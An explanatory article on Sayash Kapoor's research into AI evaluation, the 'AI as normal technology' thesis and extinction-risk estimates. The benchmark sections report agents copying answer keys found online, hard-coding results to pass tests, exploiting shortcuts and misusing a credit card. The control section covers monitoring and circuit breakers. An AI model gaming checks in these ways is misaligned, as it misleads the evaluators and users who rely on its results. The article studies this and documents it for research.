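# Sayash Kapoor on AI as Normal Technology and the Unreliability of AI Extinction-Risk Estimates

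## Who Sayash Kapoor is and how he tests claims about AI

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who studies how well AI systems work and how to test claims about them. With Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, he argues that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that people and institutions will set the pace of its effects and can keep it under control. Both men also doubt that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI can guide policy.

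Kapoor was a software engineer at Facebook before he moved to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Narayanan directs. He began his doctorate there in January 2021 (Kapoor's CV, 2025) and has since completed it. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), he and Narayanan argue that predictive AI, software that forecasts what a particular person will do, makes forecasts too weak for high-stakes decisions such as bail or hiring. Their newsletter had the same name until September 2025, when they renamed it "AI as Normal Technology" because they wanted to write more about AI's medium-term future (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a nonprofit that studies how society can adapt to advanced AI, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Kapoor will join the School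 of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in fall 2027, according to his website.

The debate over his views has a small vocabulary of its own:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Language model | A program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text |
| AI agent | A language model set up to take many actions in sequence, using tools, with little supervision |
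| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology through the economy, as distinct from improvement in what it can do |
| Normal technology | A technology, however transformative, that spreads at human and institutional speed and stays under human control |
| Superintelligence | A hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field |
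| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | AI automating AI research, so that each generation speeds up the next |
| Alignment | Training or designing a model to behave as its developers or users intend |
| Extinction risk (x-risk) | The chance that AI causes human extinction; "existential risk" also covers permanent, irrecoverable collapse |
| Open-weight model | A model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it |
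| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already make possible |
| Nonproliferation | Policy that limits who can build or obtain capable AI models |
| Resilience | Policy that strengthens society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the models |

### Leakage and the civil-war studies

Kapoor's work on evaluation started with predictions of civil war that looked too accurate. Between 2016 and 2019, four papers in leading journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The inputs were facts such as a country's GDP, its poverty rate and whether it was a democracy. The complex models included random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.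 Studies in the field claimed scores above 90% on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. In *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy*, Kapoor calls the reported scores suspiciously high, given how hard the future is to predict.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked the code behind published studies for errors. Their literature search found 124 papers. They kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared everything needed to rerun the analysis. They found errors in four of the 12, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage over logistic regression.

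All four errors were forms of leakage, a flaw in which a model is tested with information it would not have in real use. In a fair test, the model learns from a training set and is then tested on a separate test set it has never seen. Country records have many missing values, which researchers often replace with estimates computed from the rest of the table. Muchlinski and colleagues, the first of the four teams, filled the gaps in their training and test sets together, so information passed between the two. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, wrongly reused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled. Kaufman and colleagues chose inputs that included stand-ins for the outcome the model had to predict.

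Once Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In Wang's, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Logistic regression performed about as well even though political scientists had designed those models to explain past wars and had never tuned them for forecasting. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a blog post about an early version of the re-analysis, compares the corrected machine-learning models with an even simpler method. None of them beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before, and peace everywhere else.

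In the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) point out that nobody, including a careful reviewer, could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. One error was a single wrong parameter in a code base of more than 10,000 lines. The re-analysis was also possible only for papers whose authors had shared their code and data, so it does not show whether the results of the other papers would hold.

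Kapoor and Narayanan compare the civil-war result with earlier studies of children's life outcomes and of reoffending, in which large datasets and complex models also had strong limits. This research is the closest to the book's case against predictive AI. It supports a claim about particular kinds of prediction, mostly about people and societies. They accept that machine learning has improved prediction in some other fields.

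Researchers have found leakage almost everywhere they have looked for it. One model for predicting high blood pressure used as an input whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients used tissue images from the same patients for training and testing. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan had counted 648 affected papers across 30 fields in an online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which shares the preprint's title. The count is a poor guide to how common the problem is overall, because it pools whatever reviews exist. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The total of 648 is probably too low, though, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

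Kapoor has pushed for disclosure as the remedy. Under *REFORMS*, a checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on, authors are asked to state clearly and precisely the decisions they made in designing a study, because each one can change the conclusion. Authors and referees decide which items apply. Kapoor and Narayanan had already proposed a 21-question form for leakage. A researcher who fills it in has to argue that the test data stayed separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases resemble the ones the scientific claim is about. Researchers can still answer falsely, and no one can check their answers unless they share their code.

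Language models have a version of the problem, usually called contamination, in which the model has already seen test questions or answers. Kapoor's team ran into a case in 2025 with TAU-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, for an airline among others. The benchmark's official code included an agent whose instructions contained a few worked examples, some of which were real benchmark items. The team noticed only after paying for a large set of runs, and had to throw out that agent's results.

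### Costs and shortcuts in agent testing

Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions, because one task may take hundreds of steps and cost a lot of money. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors argued that evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy. Kapoor explains in his research summary that an agent that is 1% more accurate but costs 100 times as much still tops a leaderboard that ranks only by accuracy. This gives developers an incentive to build agents that are too expensive to use.

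*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) put this into practice. It reports 21,730 trials with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now outdated, but the gaps in cost are still instructive. On one web-browsing benchmark, two agents scored within two percentage points of each other, though one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

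The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs for odd behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. On a benchmark of web-research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent found the answer key online, either in the published dataset or in a paper, and copied from it. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results straight into their code to pass the tests. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card. Eight copied answers among thousands of runs do not show that the scores as a whole were unreliable, but a score can hide how an agent behaved. Web benchmarks of this kind, for example, give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number.

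For the leaderboard, the team compared 36 pairs of runs in which the same model worked with less or more "reasoning", the text a model writes to itself before it answers. In 21 of the 36, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract and Kapoor's research summary both describe this as a fall in accuracy in most cases, which is an overstatement because the 21 include ties. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, which made up three of the four models compared, at 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words. The finding is good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help the agents of 2025, but it should not be treated as a general rule.

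CORE-Bench shows how quickly benchmark results can become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues built it in 2024 from 90 published papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, an AI agent gets a paper's code, data and introductory notes, and has to reproduce the results without further instructions. The best existing agent scored 7%. An agent the team designed for the task scored about 20%, and by 2025 the top score was above 50%.

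By June 2026, agents had almost no room left to improve on the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a top score of 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and several other agents missed only one task. They also wrote 19 more tasks, mostly in fields the original had left out, such as physics and engineering, and the best agents again scored at or near 100%.

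Once agents were good enough to finish most tasks, their logs revealed errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answer keys and problems nobody could solve, and shortcuts in 20 tasks. Some of the agents' apparent failures had therefore been due to errors in the benchmark, and some of their apparent successes had come from shortcuts.

The software around the model, called the scaffold, mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold but only 51% with the one Kapoor's team had built for the benchmark in 2024. Yet that older scaffold produced the perfect score when paired with Claude Opus 4.6. Reporting only that GPT-5.4 scored 51% would have been accurate but badly misleading.

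Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the field is wrong to retire a benchmark once accuracy no longer distinguishes between agents. Agents can still differ in cost, and two with the same score differed by about 60%. They can also differ in how well they judge their own success, which the tested agents did poorly. Across repeated runs, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence hardly distinguished their successes from their failures.

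The team also tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent, in random order. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the gain, because five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did essentially all the work. The experiment was small and the participants were testing their own hypothesis, but this is a favourable result for agents on a real research task, from a group known for scepticism.

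### Why retrying has a ceiling

A common way to improve a weak model's results is to let it retry until its answer passes a check. Programmers do this with unit tests, short programs that test whether code works correctly. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Kapoor and co-authors proved that retrying can improve results only up to a limit if the check sometimes passes wrong answers.

Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The checker passes every right answer, and passes a wrong one with probability *f*. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways: a right answer passes, with probability *p*; a wrong answer passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*; or the answer fails and the model tries again. A retry starts the same lottery over, so the share of accepted answers that are right never changes:

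$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05 this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 83%. More attempts make it likelier that some answer passes, but they add wrong answers along with right ones:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 3 | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| 10 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | under 1% |

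A stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first try beats this weaker one, no matter how many times the weaker one retries. To match it, the weaker model would need a checker that passes fewer than 3% of wrong answers.

The problem is worse on hard tasks. If *p* is 0.01 and the checker is the same, only about one accepted answer in six is right. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and the easy ones tend to pass early, so later retries fall more and more on tasks where a pass is weak evidence that the answer is right. This matters most when mistakes do serious harm. If a wrong answer does eight times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer in the 83% example does more harm than good on average. Kapoor reports that at this ratio, with an older open-weight model on a coding benchmark, the best policy was to sample once and stop. The incorrect programs that passed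 also tended to have lower-quality code, on measures that benchmarks usually leave out.

The proof covers only resampling against a fixed, imperfect checker. A model that reasons longer before it answers can raise *p*, and a better checker lowers *f*. If *f* is zero, as it nearly is when software verifies a formal mathematical proof, the ceiling disappears and enough resampling will produce a correct answer.

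### From flawed tests to future systems

Kapoor's work questions the evidence for claims about AI without arguing that AI does not work. Kapoor and Narayanan write beside their online list that a failed reproduction does not mean the claim is wrong, only that the evidence for it falls short or that it holds more narrowly than stated. Showing that a test was flawed removes a reason to believe in a capability, but it is not evidence that the capability is missing, let alone that it will be missing in two years. Agents, for example, surpassed the 7% on CORE-Bench before the next round of papers had finished peer review.

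The civil-war studies come closest to showing a lasting limit on what AI can predict, because too little of what causes a war may be recorded in advance for even a more capable model to predict it. But the re-analysis tested specific models on specific datasets, and richer data could change the result.

The gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is the problem most likely to remain as models improve. Every benchmark described here has answers that someone can check, but much valuable work does not, including the open-ended research on which Kapoor and his colleagues have begun to test agents. An agent that reproduces a paper's results in half the time also does not double the pace of science, because someone still has to decide which papers are worth reproducing and what to do when the results do not hold up.

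## Why he expects AI to change society slowly

Kapoor's larger argument, which he makes with Narayanan, is about what happens after AI becomes capable of the tasks he tests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean "minor". They offer slow change as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

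### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into society into four stages. Slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
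| Innovation: products that use them | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Models are capable but unreliable; developers need feedback from users |
| Adoption: people start using the products | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time; mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion: organisations and rules adapt | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganise; laws and norms have to change |

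The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers often learn what is wrong with a product only when people use it. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they had to practise on real roads, which took more than two decades. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, says his argument includes a further delay because people may not want to test a system that still has bugs. Much of the knowledge inside companies is also secret or unwritten, and society limits how fast anyone can run experiments on people, whether with drugs or economic policy.

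Diffusion tends to be the slowest stage. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they had redesigned their factories around electricity, which took decades. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite US air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also expect some gains to cancel out, as when both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many briefs and neither is better off.

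The essay's main example of a safety limit on high-stakes uses is a tool from Epic, a hospital software supplier, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests. But when University of Michigan researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and raised an alert in 18% of stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). On those figures, only about one alert in eight was correct. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, from Pew Charitable Trusts, Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the tool for their own patients.

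The case supports caution, but it is weak evidence that adoption will be slow, because safety concerns slow adoption only if buyers check a tool before they buy it. Michigan's hospital was already using this one even though nobody had published an independent validation of it.

The essay's adoption figures are better evidence. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. AI adoption looks faster than that of personal computers, which had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but a computer cost far more to try, and the comparison doesn't account for hours of use.

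In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who have access to a capability may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new AI features reach everyone at once, whereas people came to the internet gradually, as prices fell. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel much faster.

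In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion is a reason to expect slow effects on jobs but does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

### Superintelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence, as people usually picture it, is an incoherent idea. This matters because institutions could not set the pace of change if an AI became capable enough to push them aside. The usual picture puts every mind on one scale, with animals below humans and a future AI far above humans. But people today can do vastly more than their distant ancestors with nearly the same genes, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think the fair comparison is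 between AI alone and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, which does not automatically bring power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

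Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI can far outdo people at chess because chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, and that few real-world tasks are like that. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasting teams are already close to the limit that chance imposes.

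Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this in his response, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". He argues that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological maximum, since better data, training and tools, including AI, keep raising what people can do. That is a fair answer, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because the more AI the human team may use, the less we can learn from a tie between the two sides.

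In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman raises another objection, which doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. He points out that AI working only at human level could still have large effects through speed and numbers. For example, a company might run a million copies of its best engineer. None of them would need to be smarter than a person with good tools, so showing that superintelligence is incoherent does not rule out this scenario. The case against it has to rest on bottlenecks and human control.

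Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, and they do not think this depends on solving alignment. Operators can give a system only the access its job requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits. They can also use simpler, more trusted AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the business would lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and overseeing it.

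Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market, backed by regulation, to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. This is the weakest step in their argument, because as AI becomes more reliable, oversight prevents fewer errors and the delay it causes becomes a relatively bigger drawback. They recognise the temptation to cut people out but expect the safety risks to limit it. Newman concludes that the thesis depends on a prediction that nothing will quickly produce AI general enough to break the historical pattern, and on people choosing not to give up oversight.

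If the effects depend on all this, no single invention should trigger them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no level of capability would make AI's effects sudden. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Because definitions vary so much, they think people might not know whether someone had built it, even afterwards.

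### Can AI do AI research?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the development most likely to prove Kapoor and Narayanan wrong. Narayanan told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that it would be no exception to the historical pattern. The guide explains that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote to the same guide, however, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if RSI arrives.

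Kapoor's group tests for recursive self-improvement through a project called CRUX, which gives agents long, messy tasks and studies their logs in detail. In an earlier test, an agent built an iPhone app and published it almost entirely on its own. Success was easy to check in that test because the app was either in the store or not, but researchers often cannot tell whether a project is going well.

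In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, released in July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, separate computing power for experiments, web access and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a top conference.

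They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents could handle the engineering, though. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators. Of the 11 who had answered a question about it beforehand, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents showed poor judgement. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped its early ideas after weak tests, mostly on artificial data, and then argued that no detector of the kind could exist. Over 15 rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their credits unspent. However, they did not fake results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence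 went against them.

The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw much the same failures. This agent did find a real-world dataset. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the work, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. They had also spent months on their research, and nobody gave a human team six days for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped agents that left their budgets unused. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence.

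The result may not last. The AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints as the human graders, so developers might be able to train agents on such feedback, although the reviewers were tested on only two papers, both bad, and might not recognise a good one. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues described tests of improved models as still to come. Agents took about two years to go from 7% to a perfect score on CORE-Bench, so a failure in mid-2026 is weak evidence of how they will perform in 2028.

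Even agents with good judgement might not set off explosive progress. In the newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Suppose AI makes its part of research 100 times faster. If that part is half of the work, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it is 90%, research goes about nine times as fast, and if it is 99%, about 50 times. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the overall gain would be small if many bottlenecks remain. But a ninefold gain would fit a decade of progress into about 13 months, even though a tenth of the work would still go at its old speed. This arithmetic therefore supports slow progress only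 if a large share of the work is hard to automate, and nobody has measured that share well.

### Disputes with the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which came out two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*, describes how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Alexander considers this recursive self-improvement the central disagreement, and he was surprised that the essay barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they should have been more explicit, but they still do not consider it central, because they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even if it happens.

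Alexander also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast AI is spreading. People who think it is spreading fast often cite its use in risky professions. For instance, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Their correction is sound, but those figures are now old.

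Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his co-authors also consider it a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan offer no scenario for what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such scenarios are uninformative because human choices could lead to very different futures. They cite a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo that proved "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. This supports their view that social effects are hard to predict, but it is also a reason to take Kokotajlo's technical forecasts seriously, including those about RSI.

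In a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement is about whether such a system is possible and when it might come.

Other critics doubt that the thesis has any definite content. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology asked what could refute it if diffusion can be fast or slow, and harms large or small, and all of this can count as normal. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that automating much of human work would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They call their core claim "almost tautological" and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They think the claim still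 needs stating because believers in imminent superintelligence reject it.

The reply defends the framework, but if the framework fits any speed of change, it gives no reason to expect slow change. Events could refute only its specific claims that change will take decades rather than years, that AI will have no large advantage over people in forecasting or persuasion, and that people will remain in control.

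### The evidence of 2026

The strongest evidence against those claims comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because of such progress in mathematics, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

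Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof. That is true, but finding a proof can also mean abandoning a failed approach and trying a new one, which the agents in the July study did badly. Proofs found by AI therefore make it less likely that poor judgement will hold AI back for long, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital or a law firm will change.

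The figures on AI use at work are more favourable to Kapoor. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that year-on-year growth in output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1%, at the low end of its range over the past two years. These figures are evidence against claims that AI has already transformed work, but only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, in which the largest changes come after AI automates AI research.

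In their November 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues keep their central claim that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of change. But they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they give RSI, which the 2025 essay hardly discussed, a leading place on the research agenda. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

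The larger change is that Kapoor and his colleagues now look for ways to reduce the bottlenecks. In the 2025 essay, they cited these bottlenecks mainly as reasons to expect slow change. Clinical trials, for example, limit how much patients gain from faster drug discovery, so they now ask how to speed up drug testing, including by computer simulation. If reforms like that succeed, AI will change society sooner than the 2025 essay led readers to expect.

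## Why he rejects extinction probabilities as a guide to policy

A government might want to restrict AI in case Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong that change will be slow. People who favour restrictions often cite an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. One researcher at Anthropic put that chance above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

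In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of AI extinction risk. They don't object to researchers making these estimates or companies using them. But a government can restrict people's freedom, and in a liberal democracy it must justify doing so with reasons those people could not reasonably reject. If it stops a company from releasing an open-weight model, it has to explain why to everyone who would have benefited, and it can't do that by citing a number with no method behind it. Their objection is empirical, since they accept that one-off events can have probabilities and that better evidence could one day make these forecasts usable.

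Kapoor and Narayanan had opposed restrictions before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. They replied in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that the letter distracted from harms already happening, such as errors by people who trust chatbots too much. They also thought containment suited nuclear weapons better than language models, which are far cheaper to build and rely on widely known methods.

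### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to judge whether anyone can build superintelligence (a concept they later called incoherent) or whether people would lose control of it.

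Even thousands of past cases may not make an extinction estimate reliable if all of them are small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to the death of all humanity. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the estimate assumes it continues for another seven. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

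A forecaster can also estimate risk from theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the brain, but that doesn't show how likely people are to lose control of AI.

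That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph of the results.

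Few participants changed their minds. In the institute's follow-up with 22 people, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, their median estimate was 2%. When it gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to numbers one has just seen or is used to. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

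Disagreement on this scale means most of the estimates are far off, but one group could still be close to the truth, and a policymaker would need a way to tell which one.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting other things is not enough reason to trust a forecaster on extinction risk, because the skill may not carry over. If someone who is excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would take the election record as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record hardly reveals whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

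Suppose two forecasters predict many events and know the true probability of each, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The precise forecaster always reports the true probability, while the cautious one never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. How many predictions would it take before the precise forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better?

The answer depends on the scoring rule. Let *q* be the forecast, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error, so lower is better:

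$$(q-x)^2$$

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln *q* if the event occurred and ln(1 − *q*) if it didn't. Higher scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor say the test would take on the order of a hundred million predictions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

Their footnote derives these figures from powers of the 1% floor and leaves out the constants. Restoring the constants means working out the precise forecaster's average advantage per prediction, *d*, and the variance of each forecaster's score, *σ*². If the two forecast different events, the number needed is

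$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.645)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. The variance is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. This gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion predictions, so the original figures hold up, though the first is low.

But both sets of figures depend on the two people forecasting different events, so that one of them may simply get luckier questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and that luck cancels out. Only one question in a hundred then separates them. The last column below is a new calculation, which the essay does not contain. It treats the number of rare events that do happen as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare events:

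| Score | Average advantage per prediction | Predictions needed, different events | Predictions needed, same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | About 2 billion | About 140,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | About 2 trillion | About 100,000 |

Comparing people on the same questions is a normal precaution. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it had to adjust Brier scores for difficulty when its forecasters answered different questions.

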